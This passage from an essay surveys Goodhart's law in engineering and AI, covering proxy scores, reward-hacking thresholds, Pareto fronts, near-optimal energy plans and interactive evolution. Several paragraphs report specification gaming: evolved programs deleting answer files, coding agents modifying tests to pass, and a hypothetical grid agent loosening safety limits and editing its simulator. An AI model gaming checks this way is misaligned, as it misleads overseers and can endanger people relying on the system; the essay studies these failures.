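| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

An engineer who scores 100 pumps usually gets no faulty scores, but one who scores 1,000 usually gets at least one. The pump with the faulty score then ranks highest, so the engineer picks it even if it is mediocre. The results improve again only when so many pumps trigger the fault that the engineer is in effect choosing the best of those.

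Several theorists have modelled the measure as the goal plus an error and studied what happens to the goal when the measure is very high. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that errors do little harm if they follow a bell curve, but can do a great deal if they follow a power law, which makes very large values much more common. If the errors have a thicker-tailed distribution than the goal, the candidates with the highest scores tend to be worse than those just below them.

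That result assumed that the error was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and define four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as the score gets higher and higher |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The score stops distinguishing between the top candidates, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
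| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, each extra point of a very high score adds about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

to the goal, where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. For the hundred pumps a and b are both 1 and c is 0, so the formula gives one half, as before.

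Suppose the errors vary more (b = 4) and favour bad pumps (c = −1.5), perhaps because the test rewards light parts that soon break. The best of 100 pumps still scores about 3.5, but it is worth −0.9 on average, less than a pump picked at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by requiring the goal to vary more than the error, so their bell-curve result is always benign.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be large when the goal is low. The goal falls faster in this example when the tail is lighter, so the tail's weight alone doesn't determine how optimisation affects the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), by contrast, describes optimisation as going from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's. An engineer who sees only scores can't observe the error or how it relates to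 the goal, and will have to measure some candidates in another way.

### When to stop

If a substitute is useful at first and harmful later, an engineer can stop early. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example small enough to work through by hand. A language model gives one of three answers to a question:

| Answer | How often it appears | True quality | Score |
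|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.88 for the model's ordinary answers, so the score would pass a routine check. Suppose a program draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Average quality rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, because A usually beats B. With more draws, it falls as C turns up more often. By nineteen draws it is lower than with one, and with 100 draws it is only 0.47.

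Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point where quality starts to fall the hacking threshold. They state as a general theorem that, for this and similar ways of selecting answers, average quality either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, so an algorithm can find the threshold easily. This is true when quality rises and then falls as the answers' scores increase, as it does here. It isn't true in general, because the pumps with the measuring fault have two turning points, although a cautious engineer would stop at the first one anyway.

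To find the threshold, Khalaf and colleagues need true scores for a sample of answers. In one experiment they treated a larger model's judgements as the truth and trained small models to imitate them from limited and partly wrong data. When quality peaked and then declined, they could locate the peak. They also tested a gentler rule that only makes higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. In a simulation where the score was misleading for only the top 5% of answers, this rule gave about 10% more true quality than always taking the highest score, once there were about 50 answers.

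The pump's engineer could do something similar by running prototypes at speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for long enough to see the wear. Their true values would be 8.8, 14.4, 15.6 and 11.2, so the engineer would know to stop raising the speed near 3. Without a way to measure the true value of any prototype, nobody can tell where to stop.

If the true objective can be measured regularly, one can watch for problems during the search. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper about legal reasoning by AI models, tracks the correlation between the substitute score and the true one over recent outputs. A value near 1 is good, and a drift towards zero or below is a warning. But Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign outcome, in which the correlation disappears while the true objective keeps improving, would also trigger this warning. *Better Call Reward* has another measure that avoids this problem. It estimates from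 an early phase how much the substitute score normally rises for each unit of true improvement, then checks whether the score has risen by more than that.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider extremely capable AI systems that pursue a fixed score based on outcomes. They prove that, to be safe, such a score must contain at least D/p bits of information about people's preferences. D measures how far the required level of value exceeds what optimising an arbitrary score would produce, and p is the greatest chance that a capable system could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

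How serious this limit is depends on the values assumed. If the required level is 0.5, an arbitrary score would yield 0.01, and p is one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits, less than the size of many photograph files. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single outcome could take terabytes to specify, and that the system would need millions or billions of alternatives in case it could not achieve the first.

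They also prove that, with limited information, a suitable score can still improve things if the system optimises it only weakly, a result they call Goldilocks' law. In practice, developers optimise weakly by stopping training early or keeping a system close to an earlier version of itself. The theorem guarantees that a suitable degree of optimisation exists but doesn't identify it, and weak optimisation also limits what the system can achieve.

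### Scores that were good enough

An explicit score worked well for the evolved antenna on NASA's ST5 spacecraft. A simulation calculated how well each candidate matched the radio equipment and how strongly it radiated in the directions the mission required. Engineers then built the best designs and measured them before the 2006 launch.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies evolutionary search to computer programs. Language models rewrite a program, a separate evaluator scores each version, and the models then rewrite the best versions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method, which applies an algorithm from 1969 twice, needs 49. A computer can prove that the new method works for every such pair of matrices by expanding the algebra. TTT-Discover, a successor from January 2026, also trains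 the language model on the scores during the search. It improved on AlphaEvolve's result for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Some researchers treat exact or verifiable scores as immune to Goodhart's law. *EPIG-Tree* (2026), which proposes a way to train AI models, sets its allowance for over-optimisation to zero for such rewards. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) argues that its results can't come from a gameable score, because they were checked by an exact program rather than a learned judge.

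Even a mathematical checker can have a loophole. In 2025, Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems, and in one they asked it for a polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. Their checker ignored tiny differences in distance, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which solved only the approximate problem written into the checker.

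### Passing the test without doing the job

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used evolution to configure a small part of a programmable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. The score measured how much the circuit's output differed between the two tones on the real chip. The evolved circuit worked very well, but it depended on physical details of that particular chip. Some cells were not connected to the output in any normal way, yet the circuit failed without them. It also worked less well on another part of the chip or at a different temperature. Measuring the score directly avoided simulation errors, but the score covered only one place on one chip in one laboratory.

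Lehman and colleagues collected many cases in which a program scored well but defeated the purpose of the score. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) calls this specification gaming. In one case, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and the evolved program passed by returning an empty list. In another, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. The evolved program deleted the file and produced no output, so the two matched.

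Sorting also shows how such gaps arise from sensible design work. Wilkerson and Tauritz (2010), in *Outlining a Practitioner’s Guide to Fitness Function Design*, advise designers to list every requirement in the specification and turn each into part of the score. A list is either sorted or not, but evolution needs partial credit to make progress, so the designer has to measure how close the list is to sorted, which is already a substitute for the requirement.

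Adding up scores for separate criteria can also lead an optimiser to favour a design that fails one of them. One of their examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They give points for visiting the cities and more points for a short trip. Trouble can arise even if both scores use the same scale, such as 0 to 100, though they expect little. If one of ten cities is remote, a trip to all ten might earn 100 points for visits and 50 for length, while a trip that skips the remote city earns 90 and 80. The incomplete trip then scores 20 points more. The designer can disqualify incomplete trips here, but many products have several criteria on which a shortfall is a matter of degree.

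Ron Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2012 that a fault in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing had made the search results very poor. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the advertisements looked better beside bad results. An optimiser maximising either measure would have kept the fault.

The number of queries depends on how often people visit the site and how many queries they need each time. Good results should increase visits and reduce the queries needed per visit, so Bing wanted one part of the total to rise and the other to fall. Kohavi and colleagues recommended counting visits per user. This is a better substitute, but it changes so slowly that a short experiment may not detect the difference.

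Developers often use automatic tests to score coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports that some agents modify the tests to get better results. To measure such behaviour, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues gave agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set.

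The first consideration is whether a design that passes the check must also meet the need. Exact measurement doesn't distinguish these cases from the successes, because a computer can count queries and passed tests without error. Expanding the algebra checks a multiplication method for every pair of matrices, but software tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include. The antenna's check was incomplete too, but engineers knew the conditions the antenna would face in space and could measure the finished object. Thompson's score omitted conditions the circuit would have met in ordinary use.

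It also matters whether the candidate can change the check. A program can delete the answers it is checked against if it has access to them, whereas an antenna can't alter the equations that predict its performance. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid's operators can prevent the edit by running the simulator where the agent can't reach it. To stop the agent from loosening the limits, they have to notice that shutting down is sometimes better than staying connected.

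## Choosing ranges, limits and robust designs instead of one optimum

An engineer who doubts a score can still use it to narrow the options, then choose among them on other grounds. For the pump whose score left out wear, the score peaked at a speed of 5, where the pump's true value was zero. Suppose the engineer had accepted any speed that scored within 5% of the maximum, then chosen the slowest because fast machines often have hidden drawbacks. The pump would have run at about 3.9 and been worth about 12, out of a possible 15.8. This method needs no formula for wear, but the engineer has to guess correctly which speeds the score overrates.

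### Weights for one place, a front for several

When a design has several criteria, engineers often multiply each by a weight and add the results. Krähenbühl thinks these weights describe one particular environment. Suppose five pumps do the same work but differ in purchase price and in the electricity they use over their lifetimes. The total cost is the purchase price plus the cost of the electricity, so the price of a kilowatt-hour acts as the weight on electricity use.

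| Pump | Purchase price | Lifetime electricity | Total at €0.05/kWh | Total at €0.10/kWh | Total at €0.30/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €200 | 5,000 kWh | €450 | €700 | €1,700 |
| 2 | €300 | 3,500 kWh | €475 | €650 | €1,350 |
| 3 | €400 | 4,000 kWh | €600 | €800 | €1,600 |
| 4 | €420 | 3,000 kWh | €570 | €720 | €1,320 |
| 5 | €500 | 2,500 kWh | €625 | €750 | €1,250 |

Pump 1, 2 or 5 has the lowest total cost, depending on the price of electricity. Pump 2 is cheaper to buy than pump 3 and uses less electricity, so a designer can discard pump 3 without knowing that price. The other four pumps form the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another.

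Pump 4 is on the front, but no electricity price makes it the cheapest overall, so a designer who tried every possible weight would never find it. A farmer who pays €0.30 per kilowatt-hour and can spend only €450 on a pump should still buy it, because pump 5 costs more than that.

Krähenbühl argues that criteria would not conflict if designers knew the environment perfectly, because a single adaptation function would settle every trade-off. Weighting the criteria approximates that function, but only for one precise situation. The Pareto front keeps a range of designs, so a designer can choose one once the situation is known. Car makers sell such a range by offering one model with several levels of comfort and performance, at matching prices. The combinations that sell best vary with geography, income and local culture.

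The Pareto front doesn't account for criteria that nobody has listed, and as more are listed, it soon rules out very few designs. If 100 designs have random scores on two unrelated criteria, about five of them will be on the front. With ten such criteria, about 94 will be. Somebody still has to choose among them. Kloumann and Tygert, writing about fairness between people, point out that this choice is the question they wanted answered.

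### Kilograms and prices

A front also goes out of date if its criteria depend on the market. Krähenbühl therefore wants designers to separate a design's intrinsic characteristics, which depend only on the object, from those set by its environment. Most geometric details are intrinsic. The environment sets material prices, regulations, and which materials are available and what their limits are. Those limits can change because a better magnet, for example, may become available.

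Suppose pump 5 contains 6 kg of copper and pump 2 contains 2 kg. If copper rises from €10 to €20 per kilogram and the makers pass on the increase, pump 5 will cost €560 and pump 2 €320. Pump 5 is then the better buy only when electricity costs more than €0.24 per kilowatt-hour, instead of €0.20. A firm that has recorded how much copper each pump contains can work this out in seconds, but if it has recorded only total costs, it may have to repeat the whole optimisation.

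The same separation applies to limits. Krähenbühl mentions that a transformer for a nuclear power station must be small enough to travel by rail. The transformer's width is intrinsic, but the maximum permitted width depends on the railway. An engineer who treats the two separately can see which rejected designs would become possible if the railway changed its rules.

### Nearly the cheapest, but different

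Engineers who plan energy systems have a method for exploring what a cost function leaves out, called modelling to generate alternatives. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, set it out for problems in which all costs and constraints are linear:

1. Find the plan x with the lowest cost c·x that meets the technical constraints Ax ≤ b. Call its cost ν*.
2. Choose a margin ε, such as 5%, and add the constraint c·x ≤ (1 + ε)ν*.
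3. Drop cost as the objective. Instead, maximise or minimise something of interest, such as the amount of wind power.
4. Repeat with other quantities and combinations of quantities.

Suppose a region needs 100 units of electricity, and a unit costs €50 from wind, €52 from solar and €60 from gas. The cheapest plan uses only wind and costs €5,000. Allowing 5% more raises the budget to €5,250, which is enough to use only solar, or up to 25 units of gas with wind supplying the rest. An optimiser that returns only the cheapest plan leaves out these alternatives. Its answer is also fragile, because if wind cost €53, the cheapest plan would use only solar.

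*Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) traces the search for maximally different alternatives to Brill, who formalised it in 1979 and, with colleagues, in 1982. An early version, called hop-skip-jump, looks for an affordable plan that uses as little as possible of the technologies in the plans found so far. In the example, it would start from the all-wind plan and find one with no wind.

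Energy researchers have since found that very different systems can cost nearly the same. Hajikazemi and Steinke cite work by Price and Keppo that identified technologically distinct ways to cut emissions from the global energy system at nearly the same total cost. Neumann and Brown found a similar variety of renewable power systems for Europe. *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison* (2024) compared several electricity models and found that the costs of their plans differed by only 0.2–0.3%, but such models can reach similar costs with different solutions.

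The method can also show what the alternatives have in common. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) generated many designs for each of eight ways to import synthetic fuels, all costing at most 10% more than the cheapest. It separated the technologies that every affordable design needed from those that a planner could swap. A planner can commit to the necessary technologies early and leave the other choices open.

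A few alternatives may give a false picture of the rest, however. *ORACLE* (2025) notes that most search methods don't guarantee to cover the whole near-optimal range. Its own method bounds that range from inside and outside. In a linear problem, any mixture of two near-optimal plans is also near-optimal, so every plan in the region enclosed by those already found is near-optimal. Each search also sets an outer boundary that no near-optimal plan can cross. The gap between the inner region and the outer boundaries limits how much the search can have missed. Hajikazemi and Steinke sped up the step that decides where to look next. On a European electricity model, this step took the original method over eight hours by the 94th round, while theirs never took more than seven seconds in 247 rounds.

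Mixtures are less useful for a single machine. Combining half of a wind plan with half of a solar plan gives a workable plan, but there may be no workable design halfway between a 12-volt drive and a 48-volt drive. An engineer can still apply the cost margin, but has to check each alternative separately.

The ranges can also exaggerate how much choice a planner has. Schricker and colleagues studied an industrial site in Germany and found that much of the range for each technology was surplus capacity, which the site would build in addition to other equipment and hardly use. A planner therefore can't assume that capacity at the top of such a range would replace other equipment.

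### The cheapest plan and the British one

In *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, Trutnevyte (2016) used the British electricity system to investigate how wide the margin should be. She ran a hindcast, which tests a model on the past. She gave the model the historical demand and, as far as she could find them, the historical costs, and calculated the cheapest way to supply the country from 1990 to 2014. Because the demand and fuel prices were already correct, bad forecasts of them couldn't explain any difference between the model's plan and what Britain built.

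The actual system cost 9–23% more than the model's cheapest plan, depending on the assumptions about costs, technology, demand and interest. The plan relied more on coal and nuclear power, whereas in the 1990s companies built many more gas power stations than it included. Trutnevyte cites historians who attribute the rush to gas mainly to a policy of bringing new firms into the market. The regulator let distribution companies pass on the cost of gas power to customers, despite evidence that the new stations could be more expensive than those they replaced. The regulator wanted competition, which the model's cost function didn't include.

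She then generated 500 plans within 23% of the least cost. The capacities of coal, gas, oil and nuclear power and of electricity imports each varied between plans by 10 to 40 gigawatts (a large nuclear reactor supplies a little over 1 gigawatt). Some plans relied on coal and others included offshore wind. Minimising cost was therefore a poor way to predict what Britain would build, although it gave a fair estimate of the total bill.

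The 23% reflects hindsight as well as the cost of pursuing other goals. The model included the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after 2008, which nobody planning a power station in 1992 knew about. Trutnevyte also set the margin at the largest gap she had found, so the real system's cost was bound to fall inside it. A planner in 1990 who had allowed only the 5% margin from the wind and solar example would have excluded the path that Britain took.

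Later work extended these tests to 31 European countries from 1990 to 2019. Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2022), in *Accuracy indicators for evaluating retrospective performance of energy system models*, compared 24 ways to measure a model's errors and recommended using five of them together. Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic uncertainty forecasting in electricity system models in 31 European countries*, used past errors to put probability ranges around new projections. In one test, they measured how wrong the model's projections from 1990–2009 had been at each number of years ahead, used those errors to calculate ranges, and checked the ranges against 2011–2019. In the preliminary results, the best way to calculate a range differed between technologies, so a planner can't use the same margin for all of them.

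### Designs for more than one future

A margin around the cheapest plan still assumes one set of prices. Engineers can instead score each design under several possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in all of them. *Fuzzy fitness functions applied to engineering design problems* (2005) notes that evolutionary methods can produce robust designs if the program varies the operating conditions while it scores the candidates. But the engineer still has to combine the scores, and the result can depend on how. Suppose three futures are equally likely, and designs P and Q score as follows:

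| Design | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 | 6 |

Regret is the difference between a design's score and the best score any available design achieves in the same future. P's regret is at most 3 points, while Q's is 6 if the first future occurs. An engineer who maximises the average score or minimises the largest regret will choose P, but one who maximises the worst score will choose Q.

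None of these criteria is neutral. A firm with hundreds of products can choose by the average because its good and bad luck will roughly cancel out, but this doesn't work for a firm that would go bankrupt with a score of 4. The average also depends on probabilities that may be guesses. If the first future's probability falls below about 29% and the other two are equally likely, Q has the higher average.

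Minimising the largest regret can make the choice between two designs depend on a third that nobody wants. Suppose someone proposes design R, which scores 0, 4 and 11. The best available score in the third future rises from 6 to 11, so P's largest regret becomes 8 while Q's stays at 6. By this rule the engineer should now switch from P to Q, although neither design has changed.

Minimising the largest regret can still be a sensible choice when the alternatives are real. Schricker and colleagues planned the German site's energy supply from 2025 to 2045 under seven price scenarios, in which the 2045 carbon price ranged from €74 to €700 per tonne. They made the cheapest plan for each scenario and calculated what it would cost in the others. In its worst scenario, each of these plans cost 6.1% to 30.9% more than the best plan for that scenario. The plan that minimised this largest extra cost,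 or regret, never cost more than 2.2% extra. It was the only one with connections to both the gas and hydrogen grids, and its boilers could burn either fuel.

They also measured how much freedom the planner gained as the allowed regret rose. With 3.5% allowed in every scenario, the planner could already vary the capacities of the different technologies over ranges about 60% as wide as with 10%, though much of this freedom was the surplus capacity.

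The 2.2% holds only for those seven scenarios, and a set of scenarios can fail to include what actually happens. *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020) describes a study of American energy forecasts from the 1970s. Actual consumption in 2000 was at the very bottom of their range, partly because the forecasters underestimated shocks like the oil crises, which made people use energy more efficiently. A design robust across all those forecasts would probably have been too big.

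Engineers can try to build in flexibility for changes that nobody has listed. In *Evolutionary Mechanics*, Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues (2011) borrow an idea from biology called degeneracy, in which different parts can each do several jobs and their abilities partly overlap. Suppose three vehicles must do one job each, carrying water, people or fuel, which gives ten possible combinations of jobs. If each vehicle can carry only one kind of load, different from the others, the fleet can handle only the combination with one job of each kind. If one vehicle can carry water or people, another people or fuel, and the third fuel or water, the fleet can handle seven of the ten.

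In simulations of vehicle fleets by Whitacre and colleagues, degeneracy, where different vehicles can do some of the same jobs, made the fleets much more robust to unpredicted changes without making them less efficient. Whitacre and colleagues observe that engineers routinely eliminate degeneracy because they like each part to have one clear purpose. The fleets were not designed for the specific changes they faced, but someone had still written the program that generated those changes. In a real fleet, a vehicle that can do two jobs may also cost more than a specialist.

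### Passing instead of winning

If a firm needs a score of at least 5 to stay in business, it has a reason to choose Q, which reaches that score in every future, while P reaches it in only one. The firm can make this choice without knowing how much better 14 is than 8.

*Viability Evolution* (Mattiussi and Floreano, 2003) brings this kind of test into evolutionary algorithms. It separates selection, which compares individuals with one another, from elimination, which tests each one against a fixed challenge. In Darwin's examples, two dogs competing for food in a famine are in a contest, but a plant at the edge of a desert has to survive the drought however well its neighbours do. A fitness function ranks individuals against one another, so it represents only contests. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg illustrated elimination by imagining small vehicles driving on a table. Someone copies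 them, with occasional mistakes, and any vehicle that falls off the edge is eliminated.

Setting a limit usually takes less knowledge than writing a score. An engineer may know the temperature at which a motor's insulation fails without knowing how much money a cooler motor is worth. Mattiussi and Floreano argue that conventional algorithms seldom use the knowledge engineers have and require knowledge that engineers lack. Their algorithm both eliminates and ranks candidate designs, and lets the population shrink or die out. Extinction would be a useful warning that the limits may be impossible to meet together, although the search may also have started in the wrong place.

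Pass-or-fail limits don't show a search program which of two failed designs came closer to passing. To guide the search, the engineer can start with loose limits and tighten them gradually, but deciding which to tighten first requires some of the same judgement as choosing weights.

Kloumann and Tygert suggest more broadly that people who design algorithms should set boundaries instead of trying to specify the best outcome in advance. Their model is the legal system, which mostly forbids things and reacts to new problems. They argue that boundaries can be more robust than an objective when people disagree or cheat. They also think that constraints such as existing technology and regulations usually affect outcomes more than any optimisation within those constraints.

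Kloumann and Tygert base part of their case against single scores on a result in statistics by James and Stein. When someone estimates three or more unrelated averages from equally noisy measurements, letting each estimate depend on the measurements of the others lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true averages are. Kloumann and Tygert find it bizarre that unrelated data should help, and blame the practice of adding all the errors into one number. The method is still reasonable for someone who cares only about the total error, but it is a poor choice for someone who needs one particular estimate, which may get worse.

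They concede that boundaries fail if too many people push against them, and an optimiser pushes against them all the time. *The Evolution of Optimality* (Zeleny, 2005) gives an example in which a firm makes amounts x and y of two products and maximises 400x + 300y within limits on five resources. The best plan earns 2,375 and uses up two of the resources completely. If one of these two limits had been a safety limit that was slightly wrong, the optimiser would have chosen a plan exactly where the error mattered. An engineer who uses limits should therefore leave a safety margin, or stop searching once a design passes comfortably.

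Zeleny uses the example to make a different objection, that nobody can optimise what they have fixed in advance. The five resources cost $2,600 at market prices. If the firm may spend the same money on any mixture of them, it can earn 2,938, or 24% more. The original limits came from buying a poor mixture, which the optimiser could not change. But the new plan makes none of the second product. If the old limits also protected customers who wanted both products, removing them did some harm that the objective doesn't measure.

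### Whether a group can have an objective

A firm might want its customers to choose the best of the remaining designs. A majority vote may not produce a winner, because the designs can beat one another in a cycle, like the three delivery vans.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules have problems too. If there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

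- if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- the group's order for two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- no one person's ranking always decides the result.

Minimising the largest regret fails a test similar to the condition about two options, because adding R reversed the order of P and Q.

In 1996 the engineer George Hazelrigg argued that Arrow's theorem undermines common methods of building customers' wishes into a product, because a group of customers in general has no collective preference for an engineer to maximise. He favoured maximising the firm's profit instead, so that customers affect the design through what they would buy.

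Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson replied in 1999 that combining engineering criteria is unlike holding an election. Arrow's voters supply only rankings, whereas an engineer knows the amounts involved and can judge that saving a kilogram is worth a small loss of torque. Engineering criteria also don't produce every conceivable ranking, since if lower mass is better, no ranking by mass will put the heaviest motor first.

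Scott and Antonsson are right that Arrow's theorem doesn't stop one engineer, or a team that agrees on its trade-offs, from weighing mass against torque. Hazelrigg's objection still holds for thousands of customers if the firm knows only how each of them ranks the designs. The firm can learn more by finding out how much each customer would pay. But adding up those amounts gives more influence to people with more money, as does maximising profit, Hazelrigg's preferred objective.

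### Heaters that survive

Krähenbühl's example of electric heaters shows how much this bias can matter. In the mid-2000s, most new French houses had electric convectors, which he calls a thermodynamic scandal. They cost almost nothing to install, but their total cost over fifty years is enormous. He explains that the typical buyers, young couples with children, can't afford anything better.

Suppose convectors cost €1,000 to install and €1,500 a year to run, while a better system costs €12,000 to install and €600 a year to run. Ignoring repairs and interest, fifty years of heating costs €76,000 with the convectors and €42,000 with the better system. But a couple who can borrow the extra €11,000 only at 9% would pay €990 in interest in the first year, more than the €900 they would save, so they are right to buy the convectors. A government that can borrow at 3% would pay only €330 in interest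 that year, so it could finance the better system and recover the money from the savings in about 15 years.

By Krähenbühl's definition, the convectors are well adapted because they survive. An engineer who somehow obtained the true adaptation function and maximised it would have designed another cheap convector. So an engineer could forecast success perfectly and still not know what is worth making.

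For this reason he wants the government to change the environment. He proposes a tax on bad heating systems and public money to cover the extra cost of good ones. Households might repay this money gradually as they use the systems. Larger sales would make the good systems cheaper and better. He describes regulations as the only explicit rudders that societies have, because the market reflects only present conditions and would register the cost of pollution far too late.

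His own examples suggest that the steering can be poor. He says that regulations reflect the influence of lobbies and only sometimes the long-term public interest, and that France turned to diesel and unleaded petrol apparently for tax and environmental reasons that contradicted each other. A tax on bad heaters also needs an official definition of a bad heater. That definition is a substitute objective too, and manufacturers will design heaters to suit it.

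## Letting people, rivals and trials supply the objective during the search

Manufacturers can design heaters to suit an official definition because it is set beforehand and stays the same while they work. Other searches start without a fixed definition. A person may judge the candidates as they appear, designers may revise the requirements as they learn, or rival programs may supply harder tests. Some programs reward whatever is new. A firm can also sell a product and see whether it lasts.

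### A person in place of the formula

In interactive evolutionary computation, a human user replaces the fitness function. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, traces the method to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who bred insect-like drawings on a computer in 1986. Genes set the number and angles of a drawing's branches, the program produced mutated copies, and Dawkins chose which ones to breed from. Later programs work in much the same way. SBART, for example, shows 20 abstract images at a time, the user picks the ones they like, and the program combines and mutates the formulas behind them to make the next 20.

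Takagi's survey covers about 250 papers on subjects from music to the fitting of hearing aids. The method suits problems in which people can recognise a good result but can't specify it. In one test he describes, people adjusted the position and brightness of three lights on a computer-generated woman to suit a theme, the debut of a villainous actress. Breeding the lighting helped people with little or no experience. It made no significant difference to experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could set the lights directly.

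People don't rate consistently, but Takagi reports that this did little harm in simulations based on measurements of the inconsistency. The user also doesn't need the exact optimum, since any two results they can't tell apart are equally good. Fatigue is a more serious problem. Users normally manage 10 or 20 generations at most, and a screen holds only so many images. Twenty generations of 20 candidates require 400 judgements. If the candidates are ten-second pieces of music, listening alone takes over an hour.

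A program can reduce the user's work by learning to predict their ratings. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, tried this on a tiny vibrating mass that forms part of a micromachine, using a system of four simple rules and four machine-learning methods.

Ratings can be awkward to learn from, because users may rate each candidate relative to the others on the screen. A design with five stars in the first generation may be worse than one with three stars in the tenth. Comparisons between pairs of designs avoid this. A common model, which developers also use to train language models on human preferences, gives each design a hidden score r and assumes that

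probability of preferring a to b = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

If the value of r for design a is 1 higher than for design b, the user prefers a 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, the user prefers a 88% of the time. The program looks for a formula that predicts r from a design's features and best fits the user's choices. It can then score thousands of designs without asking the user to judge them.

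At that point the search is optimising a fixed formula again, and the highest-scoring designs may be the ones the formula overestimates. The user therefore has to keep judging designs from the current generation. Even a tireless user can judge only what they perceive. Someone at a screen can say whether they like the look of a kettle, but not whether its handle will come loose after a year.

### Changing the requirements along the way

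A user who has looked at twenty kettles may also realise that they asked for the wrong thing. Poon and Maher (1997), in *Coevolution and Emergence in Design*, call it naive to assume that a design problem stays the same while people work on it. The year before, in *Modeling Design Exploration as Co-Evolution*, they had treated design as the coevolution of a problem and its solution. Maher and Tang, in *Co-evolution as a computational and cognitive model of design*, set out an algorithm that keeps one population of requirements and another of designs:

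1. Build a fitness function for designs from the current requirements.
2. Evolve the designs until they have become similar to one another.
3. If the result isn't satisfactory, build a fitness function for requirements from the current designs.
4. Evolve the requirements until they too have become similar, then return to step 1.

Each stage is ordinary optimisation with a fixed score, but the score changes between stages. Suppose a firm wants a pump that lifts water 40 metres with one solar panel, and the best designs reach only 25. Requirements that suit those designs might allow a second panel or two pumps in series, or reduce the depth to 25 metres.

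If the search settles on 25 metres, the requirements and the designs match, but only because the requirements have become easier. Nothing in these steps distinguishes a better understanding of the problem from a lower standard, so someone still has to find out how deep the farmers' wells are.

Human designers revise their problems too. In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) gave nine industrial designers two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train. None of the nine treated the assignment as fixed. After 26 minutes, one thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He was shocked to learn that the train's toilets already emptied onto the rails through such a hole, and he decided to change that as well. Five judges gave his final design the highest score for creativity and the second-highest overall. Another designer widened the task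 from a bin to a system for getting litter off the train, then narrowed it again as time ran short.

This freedom produced less variety than the designers thought. All nine decided to collect newspapers separately and believed the idea was original. All 21 students in an earlier study had thought of it too. The information supplied to the designers mentioned newspapers in several places and gave their share of the bins' contents as 40%. People who revise a problem using the same information may well revise it in the same way.

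Maher and Tang compared their algorithm with an experienced architect's account of designing a house for a painter and a dancer. They divided the account into 539 short pieces, 121 about the requirements and 418 about the solution. The requirements came up throughout, even near the end. The architect typically spent about 11 pieces in a row on the solution, then about three on the requirements, whereas the algorithm usually spends equal time on each. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* found similar movement back and forth in the work of design teams, often when designers expressed uncertainty. But nobody built the house or installed the litter bins, so we can't learn from these exercises whether revising requirements leads to successful products.

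### Rivals that supply the tests

Sometimes the requirement is clear but it is hard to know what to test. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) searched for short sorting networks by evolving both the networks and their tests. A sorting network puts numbers in order by a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For three numbers, comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again is enough. This turns 3 2 1 into 2 3 1, then 2 1 3, and finally 1 2 3.

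In 1962, the best known network for sorting 16 numbers used 65 comparisons, and its inventors conjectured that nobody could do better. By 1969, others had reduced the number to 60.

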